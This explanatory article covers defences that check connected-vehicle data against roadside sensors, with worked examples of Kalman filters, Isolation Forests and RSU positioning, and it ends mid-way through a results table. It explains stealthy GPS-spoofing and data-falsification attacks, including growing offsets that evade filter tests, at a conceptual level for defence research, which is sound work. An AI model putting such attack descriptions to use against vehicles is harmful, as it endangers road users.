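# Using roadside sensors and computers to verify the vehicle data that transport machine learning relies on

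## Vehicle data, roadside data and how one can check the other

An infrastructure-enabled defence compares the data vehicles supply with data from roadside equipment and acts on the difference. For example, a car may report that it is waiting in the left-turn lane of an intersection when the loop detector under that lane, a wire coil that registers vehicles passing over it, has registered nothing. The car's satellite receiver may be off by a few metres, the coil may be broken, or someone may have falsified the report so that the signal gives green to an empty lane. A signal controller that receives only the car's report cannot distinguish these cases, but one that also receives the coil's reading can at least detect the discrepancy.

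Coils, cameras and radio units stand at a limited number of places because each costs money to install, while vehicles and phones report from wherever they travel. Roadside data therefore can't replace vehicle data, but they can be used to check it where they exist, and the aim is to get as much protection as possible from those places. Much of the research comes from one group, around Feilong Wang and Jeff Ban at the University of Washington, so an assumption that appears in several papers may come from that group alone.

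### What vehicles report, and what models do with it

Connected vehicles report by V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), which is radio communication with other vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Their standard message is the basic safety message. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), it mainly contains position, speed, heading and brake status, and the American standard requires ten messages a second. The European equivalent is the Cooperative Awareness Message. Other cars and roadside units (RSUs) receive these broadcasts. RSUs are radio devices beside the road that exchange messages with passing vehicles. Phones also supply positions and travel times.

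Positioning is the most immediate use. Wang (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, describes a common arrangement in which motion sensors in the car measure acceleration and turning many times a second, and software adds up these movements to track the car from its last known position. Small errors also add up, so about once a second the software uses a satellite reading to correct the estimate. If that reading is false, the same correction moves the estimate away from the car's true position.

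Road authorities use vehicle data for traffic state estimation and prediction (TSEP), which means computing quantities such as queue length, travel time or flow. A queue model can take the times at which a sample of vehicles crosses one line before an intersection and another after it, and infer from their delays how far back the queue reached. Travel-time models estimate how long a stretch of road takes to drive, and drivers or navigation services use these estimates to choose routes. Signal control then uses queue estimates, or the paths of approaching vehicles, to set the green times. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Ban, notes that a wrong queue estimate can produce a poor signal plan and longer delays, and that a wrong travel time can send drivers onto a congested road that the model has classed as free-flowing.

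### Ways of falsifying the data

Data poisoning means falsifying the data a model uses. Computer scientists usually reserve the term for training data, the records from which a model learns, and call the falsification of live inputs "evasion" or "false data injection". Transport authors use "poisoning" for both. Wang acknowledges overloading the term in the dissertation, and Wang and colleagues admit to "a little abuse of the terminology" in their survey. The broader use has some justification, because the queue model in Wang's work fits a new line to the vehicle data in every signal cycle, so the live input is also the data from which the model learns that cycle's parameters.

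Two formulas, which Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*, use to define their threats, cover most of what follows. False data injection alters the values of genuine reports:

x = x_c + Δx

Here x_c is the clean data, Δx the change and x what the model receives. If three cars took 40, 42 and 45 seconds to cross an intersection and the attacker adds 3 seconds to the middle one, the model receives 40, 45 and 45. A Sybil attack leaves the genuine reports alone and adds reports from vehicles or devices that do not exist:

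x = x_c ∪ x_p

The symbol ∪ joins the two sets, and x_p is the set of invented reports. The model now receives 40, 42 and 45 together with invented reports of, say, 60 and 61.

Either kind of attack can be stealthy, meaning that each change is small enough to pass for measurement noise. Wang writes this condition as |x − x̄| ≤ δ, where x̄ is the clean data and δ is a small limit. Wang also makes the simulated attacker respect the physics of traffic, such as the way one car follows another in a queue. Within those limits, the attacker looks for the changes that shift the model's output most. Small falsifications can therefore do a lot of damage, which makes these attacks hard to defend against.

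### What a valid certificate shows

V2X messages carry digital signatures, so an outsider cannot simply make up a message. In the United States, the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) issues the certificates behind these signatures to vehicles and roadside equipment. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the design, which an industry partnership developed with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). According to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), the sending device normally signs each message, and the receiving device verifies the signature before acting on the message. The receiver ignores any message without a valid certificate. To prevent anyone from tracking a car by its certificate, the system uses short-lived pseudonym certificates. A vehicle usually has up to 20 of these for a given week and switches among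 them, according to a fact sheet from the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a research programme of American road agencies.

A valid signature shows that the holder of an enrolled device's key signed the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the position in the message is correct. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, gives three ways in which a correctly signed message can be false. A thief may be using stolen keys, malicious software in a genuine device may change the content before the device signs it, or a sensor may be faulty. GPS spoofing can also make a signed message false without anyone touching the car. An attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals so that the receiver computes a false position, which the car then puts into its message and signs properly.

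Pseudonyms can let an attacker make one transmitter look like a group of cars. Several certificates are valid at once, so an attacker who holds them can use them simultaneously instead of in turn. 5GAA calls the result a fleet of "ghost vehicles".

The SCMS does check message content, through a layer called misbehaviour detection. Devices report messages that look impossible or improbable, and a device that crosses a set threshold goes onto a revocation list, after which others ignore it. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study gives as examples a position hundreds of miles from the receiver and a speed of 150 miles an hour. Such tests catch absurd values, but a message that places a car one lane to the left of its true position is plausible, and 5GAA concedes that an attacker who knows the detection method can stay under its threshold.

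### Why the suspect data make a poor check on themselves

A statistical filter can screen vehicle data by keeping a running estimate and rejecting any reading too far from it, but every reading it accepts also moves the estimate. Suppose a tracker rejects readings more than 3 metres from its current estimate and otherwise moves the estimate halfway towards them. The estimate starts at the true position, and each false reading is one metre further from the truth than the last.

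| Reading | Error in the reading | Distance from running estimate | Error of the estimate afterwards | Distance from the true position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Every reading is within 2 metres of the running estimate, so the filter accepts all five, and its estimate ends up 5 metres off. If the attack then stops, the next accurate reading is 5 metres from the estimate, and the filter rejects it. An independent measurement of the true position would have exposed the falsification at the third reading, where the last column passes 3 metres.

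*Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (Wang, Hong and Ban, 2022) describes the same mechanism in real positioning filters, which are more elaborate. The error in each false reading may be too small to raise an alarm, but together the errors corrupt the prediction that the filter uses to check the next reading.

Robust regression methods are sturdier than a fixed cut-off. Huber regression limits the weight of points far from the fitted line. RANSAC fits the line to many random subsets of the data and discards fits that leave too many outliers. TRIM, designed to counter poisoning, repeatedly refits the line to the points closest to it. All three still rely on a point's distance from a model fitted to the suspect data, so once false points have tilted the line, the outliers may be the accurate points. In queue-estimation tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the three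 reduced the damage from small, stealthy changes, but Huber regression and TRIM considerably reduced the error from larger, cruder ones.

### The check in five steps

Infrastructure-enabled defences fill that gap with evidence from outside the suspect data. Wang and colleagues describe three components, which come apart into five steps:

1. Obtain secure infrastructure data, roadside data that the designers assume to be free of tampering because they travel by wire or over an authenticated channel. Loop detectors and signal controllers often supply them already, and RSUs can do so if the authority encrypts the link.
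2. Compute a benchmark estimate, the value that the secure data alone give for the quantity in question. This takes a model of its own. A coil records when vehicles arrive and leave, a phone records how long a trip took, and only after both have become queue lengths can anyone compare them.
3. Measure the discrepancy. For a queue in signal cycle k, Wang uses A_k = Q_d − Q_m, the estimate from the loop detectors minus the estimate from mobile travel times. For a position, it is the distance between the satellite reading and the benchmark position.
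4. Decide whether noise or an attack explains the discrepancy.
5. Correct the estimate and tag the source, that is, mark the individual vehicle as a suspected source of false data.

Step four is the hardest, since the two estimates differ even on a day without attacks. Wang's queue detector looks at three consecutive cycles because random errors seldom produce three outliers in a row. If each cycle had a 5 per cent chance of a large random error, and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The three-cycle window protects only against random errors, so it doesn't help with a badly calibrated coil, which gives the same error in every cycle.

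The simplest correction in step five replaces the vehicle-based value with the benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the two instead, with less weight on the more uncertain value, because the benchmark has errors too. But a blend leaves part of the falsification in the result, so it suits doubtful cases better than clear ones.

Tagging extends the benefit beyond the equipped intersection, since other sites can check a tagged vehicle's reports more closely. Wang notes that a tag does not confirm an attack. In a V2X network, cars also rotate pseudonymous certificates, so a tag attached to one certificate is of little use after the car switches to another. 5GAA describes a central misbehaviour authority that can identify and revoke a device's present and future certificates, which would solve the problem but would involve a body outside the road authority.

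The whole scheme depends on the roadside data being independent, accurate enough and untampered.

For the benchmark to be independent, a falsified vehicle report must not be able to affect it. When a car is between the range of one RSU and the next, Wang and colleagues estimate its position from its last secure position and its own motion sensors, without using satellite readings. They call the resulting measures "protected". This protection relies on the motion sensors, which the study assumes to be secure because software reads them over a wire inside the vehicle.

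How accurate the roadside data must be depends on the size of the attack it needs to detect. Suppose the errors in a coil-based queue estimate have a standard deviation of 3 vehicles, those in a phone-based estimate have one of 4, and the two are independent. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 vehicles. An attack that shifts the phone-based estimate by 4 vehicles is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement, but a shift of 15 stands out. Even a poor benchmark can therefore guard against gross manipulation, and improving it reduces the largest error that an attacker can cause unnoticed.

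The least tested assumption is that the roadside data have not been tampered with. Wang and colleagues treat loop detectors as free from cyberattack because they communicate by wire, and encrypt the link between RSU and vehicle. Encryption protects data in transit, but, like a certificate, it can't stop an RSU running altered software from sending false data. The benchmark could then produce false alarms and wrong corrections.

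### Separating attacks from noise with an Isolation Forest

For step four, Wang gives both the discrepancy and its uncertainty to an Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that scores a data point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. A fixed threshold on the discrepancy would be the simplest rule, but it works poorly with several measurements at once or with noise that varies by location. For example, a 5-metre gap between satellite and benchmark position is stronger evidence of an anomaly beside an RSU than some distance beyond it, where the benchmark itself has become uncertain.

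*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method. It isolates anomalies directly, whereas most earlier detectors built a profile of normal data and flagged whatever didn't fit. It relies on anomalies being "few and different", as Liu, Ting and Zhou wrote in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, then splits the data at that value. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. In an example from the 2008 paper, reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Bucharest, an ordinary point takes 12 splits to isolate and an anomaly takes 4. The number of splits in a single tree depends largely on chance, so the method averages it over many trees.

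Suppose that in five signal cycles the two queue estimates differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 13 vehicles. The first random split falls between 0 and 13. With probability 10/13, or 77 per cent, it falls between 3 and 13 and isolates the last cycle. The averages over all possible trees are as follows.

| Discrepancy (vehicles) | Average splits to isolate | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
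| 2 | 3.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 13 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits and c is a reference value for a sample of that size (about 2.57 for five points). A score close to 1 indicates an anomaly, and a score well below 0.5 indicates an ordinary observation.

The method needs no labelled examples of attacks, and Wang notes that it works even when the training records contain no attacks. This is useful because few authorities have a recorded attack to learn from. The algorithm is not enough by itself, however. In a separate experiment on classifying vehicles by type from their trajectories, Wang trained an Isolation Forest on clean vehicle data without a roadside benchmark, and it failed to detect the stealthily poisoned points. The defence adds the discrepancy between vehicle and roadside data as an input to the forest.

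### Precision, recall and F1

Someone still has to choose the score above which the system raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also flags more honest vehicles, and 5GAA warns that false accusations can lead to dropped messages or wrongly revoked certificates. Researchers describe this trade-off with three figures. The counts below are invented for a detector that has monitored 1,000 signal cycles, 50 of them under attack.

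| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 20 |
| No alarm | 10 | 930 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. A harmonic mean stays low if either figure is low. For example, a detector that raised an alarm in every cycle would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, so its F1 would be about 0.10. The share of correct verdicts is much less informative, since it is 97 per cent for the detector in the table and would be 95 per cent for one that never raised an alarm.

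Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 5 of the 1,000 cycles were under attack and the detector performed as before, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.16. Precision measured in a test applies to a real road only if attacks are about as frequent there as in the test.

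## Checking satellite positions against roadside radio units: the method

Wang and colleagues apply the five-step check to a car's own position, using roadside units for the benchmark, to guard against GPS spoofing. The attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals that are stronger than the real ones, so the receiver locks onto them and computes whatever position the attacker chooses. This works because civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, list demonstrations on phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars, and cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels.

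Authenticating the signals would require changes to the satellites and to every receiver, and receivers would still be vulnerable to replayed recordings of genuine signals. A receiver can also check for unusual signal power or for signals arriving from the wrong direction, but measuring direction takes several antennas, and advanced spoofers can evade some of these tests. Detection alone isn't enough. Shen and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that loses its only reliable position may stop in the middle of a highway because it can't safely find the shoulder. Roadside units are attractive here because they can supply a replacement position as well as an alarm.

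### How a car combines motion sensors with GPS

The car in this design has a GPS receiver, which gives one reading a second, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a package of accelerometers and gyroscopes that gives ten. Tracking the car from its last known position using only IMU readings is called dead reckoning. An extended Kalman filter combines the GPS and IMU readings to keep a running estimate of the car's position, x̂, and a matrix, P̂, that expresses how uncertain the estimate is.

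At each IMU reading u_k the filter makes a prediction:

x_k = f(x̂_{k−1}, u_k)

P_k = F P̂_{k−1} Fᵀ + L Q Lᵀ

The function f is the motion model, which computes the new position from the old one and the measured movement. The second line updates the uncertainty. F describes how an error in the old position carries over into the new one, Q is the size of the IMU noise, and L describes how that noise affects the position. A turning car does not follow a linear equation, so the software replaces f with a linear approximation at every step, which is why the filter is called "extended". F and L come from that approximation.

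When a GPS reading z_k arrives, the filter corrects its prediction:

K_k = P_k Hᵀ (H P_k Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂_k = x_k + K_k (z_k − H x_k)

P̂_k = P_k − K_k H P_k

H converts the filter's position into the form in which GPS reports it, and R is the size of the GPS noise. K_k, the Kalman gain, sets how much of the gap between reading and prediction the filter adds to its estimate. The gain is high when the prediction is uncertain and low when GPS is noisy. (Wang and colleagues print an extra factor in the middle equation, apparently by mistake. The version above is the standard one, which Shen and colleagues also use.)

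If a filter tracks only a car's sideways position, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose its prediction has a variance of 1 square metre and the GPS readings have a variance of 3 square metres, which is a standard deviation of about 1.7 metres. The gain is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If GPS puts the car 2 metres to the right of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate half a metre to the right. The variance of the estimate drops to 0.75, and if IMU noise adds 0.25 over the next second, the variance is back to 1 when the next reading arrives.

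### A constant offset and a growing one

Wang and colleagues model two attacks. The first adds a fixed offset of 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane, to every GPS reading from start to finish. The other adds an offset that starts small and grows:

c_k = m · n^k

Here k is the number of GPS readings since the attack began, which at one reading a second is also the time in seconds. With m = 1.0 and n = 1.07, each offset is 7 per cent larger than the last. The offset starts at 1 metre and reaches about 1.1 metres after 2 seconds, 1.5 after 6 and 3.9 after 20. The simulated attacks last between 5 and 35 seconds, 20 on average, so an attack of average length ends at about the same offset as the constant attack. A 35-second attack would reach nearly 11 metres.

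Errors of this size are serious for an automated car. The steering software keeps the estimated position in the centre of the lane, so if the estimate drifts right, the car moves left. Shen and colleagues calculate that on a local road an error of 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off the pavement, and 2.4 metres is enough to put it in the oncoming lane.

The growing offset is a simplified form of FusionRipper, an attack that Shen and colleagues designed to test whether extra sensors protect a car from spoofing. They mainly attacked the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo driving system. This software combines GPS and an IMU with LiDAR, a laser scanner whose measurements it matches to a detailed map. LiDAR usually protected the car. Even when the researchers searched exhaustively for the most damaging offsets over ten seconds, most attempts on a recorded drive moved the position estimate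 by less than half a metre, because five LiDAR positions arrived between GPS readings and corrected it.

In 14 per cent of cases, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. This mostly happened when the filter and the LiDAR positions were both unusually uncertain, so GPS received more weight. Once the false readings had moved the estimate far enough, the filter's outlier test began to reject the accurate LiDAR positions. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. In FusionRipper, the attacker therefore waits for such a moment and then exploits it with growing offsets. On the Apollo recording, the full attack could take the car off the road from 98.0 per cent of starting points, while growing offsets alone could do so from 10.1 per cent. The researchers used recorded and simulated drives and did not spoof a real self-driving car.

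Wang and colleagues leave out the waiting stage, which makes sense for a car without LiDAR. GPS is the only source of absolute position in their filter, so the attacker has no competing sensor to overcome. When Shen and colleagues removed the LiDAR input from their own simulation, the error grew exponentially without any waiting. However, this simplification means that tests of the roadside defence provide little evidence about cars with LiDAR. The growth of 7 per cent per reading is also slower than any rate in Shen and colleagues' main experiments, where the lowest was 10 per cent. Slower growth does less damage in a given time but is harder to notice.

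### Why tests inside the filter miss the growing offset

Kalman filters commonly come with a chi-squared test for outliers. It takes the gap between the GPS reading and the prediction, r_k = z_k − H x_k, and divides its square by the variance the gap should have. In matrix form this is

NEES_k = r_kᵀ S_k⁻¹ r_k, with S_k = H P_k Hᵀ + R

Wang and colleagues call the result the normalized estimation error squared, or NEES. If the noise follows a normal distribution, NEES follows a chi-squared distribution, and the filter treats a reading as an outlier when NEES exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold. In one dimension, the NEES of a valid reading exceeds it 5 per cent of the time.

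In the one-dimensional example, S is 1 + 3 = 4, so a reading raises an alarm if it is more than 3.9 metres from the prediction. Without random noise, a constant offset of 4 metres gives a NEES of 16/4 = 4, which is just enough to raise the alarm immediately. With noise, about half of such readings would pass. Each one that passes moves the estimate a metre closer to the false position, so the next is more likely to pass.

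The growing offset does much better. The table follows the same filter through 20 seconds of it, again without random noise.

| Seconds since the attack began | Offset in the GPS reading (m) | Gap between reading and prediction (m) | NEES | Error of the estimate afterwards (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
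| 10 | 1.97 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 3.23 |

NEES is highest at the first false reading and never comes near 3.841. As with the simple tracker above, the estimate follows the false readings, so the gap stays small. If the attack continued, the test would raise no alarm until about 43 seconds in, when the GPS position would be about 18 metres off. If the attacker stopped after 20 seconds, the next genuine reading would be 3.2 metres from the estimate, with a NEES of 2.6, ten times the highest value from any false reading.

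A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is meant to catch small errors that persist. In its usual form, it keeps a running total that never falls below zero. For each new reading, it adds the NEES minus a fixed allowance, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues note that the allowance and threshold are hard to choose for a real road.

The allowance has to exceed the average NEES of genuine readings, or the total would climb even without an attack. In one dimension that average is 1. The growing offset adds at most 0.25 at the first reading and less than 0.2 for the rest of the 20 seconds, so with an allowance of 1.25 or more, the attack produces no steady rise in the total. A smaller allowance would let the total grow slowly, but chance runs of noisy readings would also raise it. The weakness is in CUSUM's input, which comes from the filter under attack.

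Wang and colleagues also compare their design with a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The SVM learns a boundary around data from normal driving and flags anything outside it. Like an Isolation Forest, it needs no examples of attacks. They describe the SVM as sensitive to outliers and prone to false alarms, and say it may detect that sensors disagree without identifying which one is wrong. They test one version of the SVM without roadside data and another with the same inputs as their own detector. The comparison helps to separate the benefit of the roadside data from that of the Isolation Forest.

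### Finding a position from one roadside unit

To escape this circularity, the car needs a position that does not depend on GPS. Each RSU broadcasts its own coordinates, and the receiver can infer its distance to the RSU from the signal's strength or travel time, a technique called ranging. Signal strength is easier to use because receivers already measure it. *CV2X-LOCA* (2023) describes an RSU-based positioning system that reads signal strength from a built-in indicator that accompanies standard messages.

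Travel time can be more precise but requires very accurate clocks. The distance is the travel time multiplied by the speed of light (*V2X-Based Vehicular Positioning*, 2019), so an error of ten billionths of a second shifts the result by 3 metres. In simulations in *Sidelink Positioning* (2025), a review of positioning by direct radio links between devices, accuracy dropped sharply when the clocks at the two ends were out of sync. Half-metre accuracy from arrival times also required at least 100 megahertz of radio spectrum. The simulations did not include RSUs, but an RSU that relied on one-way travel times would have the same clock problem.

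Wang and colleagues use the method from *An Efficient V2X Based Vehicle Localization Using Single RSU and Single Receiver* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2019), which needs one roadside transmitter and one receiver in the car. According to Wang, the method obtains the car's distance from the transmitter using signal strength alone. A single distance only places the car somewhere on a circle around the transmitter, so the method combines several distances, measured as the car drives past, with the car's own record of its movement between measurements.

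The geometry is simple. Let p be the car's starting position relative to the RSU, s the distance and direction it then travels, and d₀ and d₁ its distances from the RSU before and after. Then

d₁² − d₀² = 2 p·s + |s|²

The only unknown is p, which appears only in the first power, so the equation is linear. Suppose a car is 13 metres from an RSU, drives 12 metres due east, and is then 5 metres from it. The equation becomes 25 − 169 = 24x + 144, which gives x = −12, so the car started 12 metres west of the RSU. By Pythagoras, it was also 5 metres north or south of it. Measurements from a straight drive can't distinguish north from south, but measurements around a bend can, as can a map showing which side of the road the RSU is on.

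Each further distance adds an equation, and soon there are more equations than unknowns. Ma and colleagues solve such a system by weighted least squares, a standard way to find the position that best fits all the measurements. *An Efficient GPS-Free Vehicle Localization Algorithm Using Single Roadside Unit and Receiver* (2018) describes an earlier version in which the IMU and the odometer measure the car's movement. The calculation needs no trial and error and took 0.13 milliseconds on Wang and colleagues' computer.

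It is less clear how accurate the result would be on a real street. Ma and colleagues describe "meter level accuracy" as achievable, while Wang and colleagues write that positioning with RSUs can reach centimetres. Wang and colleagues cite *High Accuracy GPS-Free Vehicle Localization Framework via an INS-Assisted Single RSU* (Khattab, Fahmy and Abdel Wahab, 2015), but its abstract gives an error "as low as 1.8 meters". Even the least accurate benchmark in Wang and colleagues' tests is better than that, with 95 per cent of its errors within 1 metre. If real RSUs are accurate to 1.8 metres, the benchmark would be about as noisy as GPS. It would still be useful, but it would take longer to expose a small offset.

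### Keeping a benchmark between roadside units

RSUs will not cover every road. In the tests' standard layout, they are 1,500 metres apart and each has a range of 500 metres, which leaves a 500-metre gap in coverage between neighbouring units. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cross that gap, which is longer than any of the simulated attacks lasted.

The car therefore runs a second, separate motion model. At the last RSU position, x_k^RSU, the software starts this model and then feeds it IMU readings only:

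x_t^RSU = f(x_{t−1}^RSU, u_t)

P_t^RSU = F P_{t−1}^RSU Fᵀ + L Q Lᵀ

These are the prediction equations of the main filter, without the GPS correction. The second model supplies a position to compare with each GPS reading, so the check also works when the car has no RSU in range.

P^RSU is meant to express how much error builds up without corrections, assuming that IMU errors are white noise, meaning that each is independent of the one before. Real accelerometers can also have a constant bias, which causes a position error that grows with the square of time. A bias of only 0.02 metres per second squared would put the position off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 13 metres after the 36 seconds between RSUs. The 13-metre error is larger than most of the offsets the check is meant to detect, and P^RSU would understate it. Wheel sensors could limit the drift by measuring speed directly. Wang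 and colleagues suggest using the shape of the road as a further constraint, since a car is unlikely to be inside a building.

### From three features to a decision

For each GPS reading the software computes three numbers, or features. One is the NEES from the main filter. The others come from the benchmark:

r_k^RSU = ‖z_k − H x_k^RSU‖

S_k^RSU = |H P_k^RSU Hᵀ + R^RSU|

The residual, r^RSU, is the distance between the GPS reading and the RSU-based position. S^RSU, the determinant of a matrix, condenses the uncertainty of the RSU-based position into a single number. It is small near an RSU and grows as the car drives away, so the detector can weigh the residual accordingly. The formula includes the ranging noise, R^RSU, where one would expect the noise of the GPS reading, R, because the residual contains GPS noise. Both are constant here, so the choice should make little difference to the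 detector.

Wang and colleagues keep NEES, even though an attacker can manipulate it, because comparing it with the other two adds information. In the 20-second example, the last false reading is 0.85 metres from the main filter's prediction but 3.87 metres from the car's true position, which is where an accurate benchmark would be. A low NEES with a high residual suggests that the main filter has followed false readings. The opposite pattern suggests that GPS is correct and the filter is wrong, as it would be just after an attack.

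An Isolation Forest then classifies the reading as spoofed or genuine. Wang and colleagues train it on features from drives without spoofing. Where GPS is noisy, they give it the features of the last three readings together, nine numbers in all.

The one-dimensional example shows what the benchmark and the three readings each contribute. Suppose the RSU-based position has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, and a simple 5 per cent threshold on the residual replaces the forest. GPS noise of 1.7 metres still hides small offsets, so a single residual takes 19 seconds to cross the threshold, compared with 43 seconds for the chi-squared test inside the filter. Averaging three residuals reduces the noise and brings the alarm forward to 12 seconds. A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that a window of more than three readings would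 make the detector miss more attacks.

### Why the defence resets the filter

After an alarm, the software discards the GPS reading and overwrites the main filter with the benchmark:

(x̂_k, P̂_k) = (x_k^RSU, P_k^RSU)

It does the same whenever it receives a position from an RSU, whether or not the detector has raised an alarm. Passing an RSU therefore removes any error that an undetected attack has caused. Outside RSU range, the reset uses the dead-reckoned position.

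A more conventional design would treat the RSU position as another measurement in the ordinary update, which weighs new data against the existing estimate. That is sensible when P̂ reflects the filter's errors reasonably well. After a stealthy attack, P̂ is too small because the filter computed it as if the false readings were genuine. In the example, the estimate is off by 3.2 metres after 20 seconds, but the predicted variance is still 1 square metre.

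Suppose the car now obtains an accurate RSU position, with a variance of 0.06. The gap of 3.2 metres gives a NEES of almost 10, so a filter with the usual outlier test would reject the correct position, just as Apollo's filter rejected LiDAR during a take-over. If the car is between RSUs and its dead-reckoned position has a variance of 4, that position passes the test, but the gain is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so about 2.6 of the 3.2 metres of error would remain. In both cases, a reset would leave only the benchmark's own error.

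This matters most for attacks the detector catches late. Wang notes that other defences stop using GPS once they detect spoofing but leave the filter as it is. The car then continues by dead reckoning from a position that was already wrong.

However, the reset gives the benchmark full weight, so any error in the benchmark goes straight into the car's position. Close to an RSU, a false alarm does little harm because the replacement position is good. Half a minute later, a false alarm could replace a sound GPS-based estimate with a dead-reckoned one that has drifted by several metres. One remedy would be to require stronger evidence for a reset as the time since the last RSU grows. The detector already has a measure of this in S^RSU, but the reset rule itself does not account for it.

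### Protected messages, delays and time stamps

The design needs a working IMU that nobody has tampered with and RSU messages that nobody has forged. Wang and colleagues protect the messages with user authentication and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Encrypting and decrypting a message takes 0.6 milliseconds in their implementation.

AES uses the same secret key at both ends, which makes it a poor fit for broadcasts because if all passing cars shared a key, any of them could forge a message from the RSU. The coordinates of a roadside pole are hardly secret, so cars need proof of who sent the message more than they need secrecy. Digital signatures provide that proof, and Wang and colleagues mention the SCMS as a ready alternative. Neither encryption nor a signature protects the strength or timing of the radio signal, from which the car infers its distance.

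The tests also assume that RSU data arrive 100 milliseconds late. In the literature, Wang and colleagues found delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds for DSRC, an older V2X radio standard, and no more than 60 milliseconds for the newer cellular V2X, even with 150 vehicles on one channel.

A car moves a fair distance in a tenth of a second:

| Speed (km/h) | Distance travelled in 100 ms (m) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 |
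| 50 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 |
| 130 | 3.6 |

Comparing a fresh GPS reading with an RSU position that is 100 milliseconds old would therefore produce a false residual of 1.4 metres in town and 2.8 metres on a fast road. The growing attack takes about 5 seconds to reach 1.4 metres and 16 to exceed 2.8. Because the residual measures only distance, it cannot distinguish the delay error, which always lies along the road, from the dangerous offsets, which are often sideways.

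Each measurement therefore needs a time stamp for when the car took it, not when the software finished processing it. The car can then move the RSU-based position forward to the time of the GPS reading, using the IMU readings taken in between. At ten IMU readings a second, 100 milliseconds is one step of the motion model. Wang uses the same dead reckoning for late RSU data as for missing data. To keep the remaining error below 10 centimetres at 100 kilometres an hour, the time stamps must be accurate to within 3.6 milliseconds.

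When a car estimates its distance from an RSU by signal strength, a delay before transmission does no harm. The RSU does not move, so its coordinates stay correct while the message waits in a queue. The car measures the strength when the signal arrives, so only a delay after that makes the distance out of date. Distances based on one-way travel time are far more sensitive to timing, because an error of a millionth of a second in either clock shifts them by 300 metres.

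The time stamps should also come from a clock in the car that runs independently of GPS, at least from one RSU to the next. GPS receivers supply time as well as position, and a spoofer can falsify both. If the car sets its clock by GPS, the false signals can shift the time stamps and therefore the benchmark.

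## Checking satellite positions against roadside radio units: the test results

Wang and colleagues tested the design on two sets of vehicle paths. One set comes from 53 simulated passenger cars driving on highways and local streets in downtown Seattle. The other comes from 15 real vehicles whose GPS devices reported a position every second. Some were cars in two field experiments in Albany, New York, and the rest were logistics companies' trucks.

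Everything else in both sets is simulated. The researchers treated each path as the truth, used a MATLAB toolbox to generate the GPS, motion-sensor and RSU readings that a vehicle on that path would have received, and then added false offsets to the GPS readings. Their label "real-world" for the 15 recorded paths therefore describes only the paths. Nobody transmitted counterfeit signals, and no car measured its distance from a real RSU. The simulated radio signal depends only on distance and random noise, so the tests leave out reflections from buildings and blocking by trucks.

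Each attack used either the constant 4-metre offset or the growing one, and began at a random moment. Three of the five detectors tested looked for the false readings without RSU data. For detectors that needed tuning, the researchers chose the settings that worked best in these same experiments, which should have helped CUSUM in particular.

### Detection on simulated and recorded paths

In the tables below, the lag is the number of false readings that a detector missed before its first alarm. The position error is the root mean square error over the whole trip, including the time before and after the attack. The last five columns are for the growing offset. These are the results on the simulated Seattle paths:

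| Detector | F1, constant offset | F1, growing offset | Precision | Recall | Lag (readings) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 3 | 5.69 |
| CUSUM | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 14 | 4.58 |
| One-class SVM, no RSU data | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4 | 5.01 |
| One-class SVM with RSU data | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.36 |
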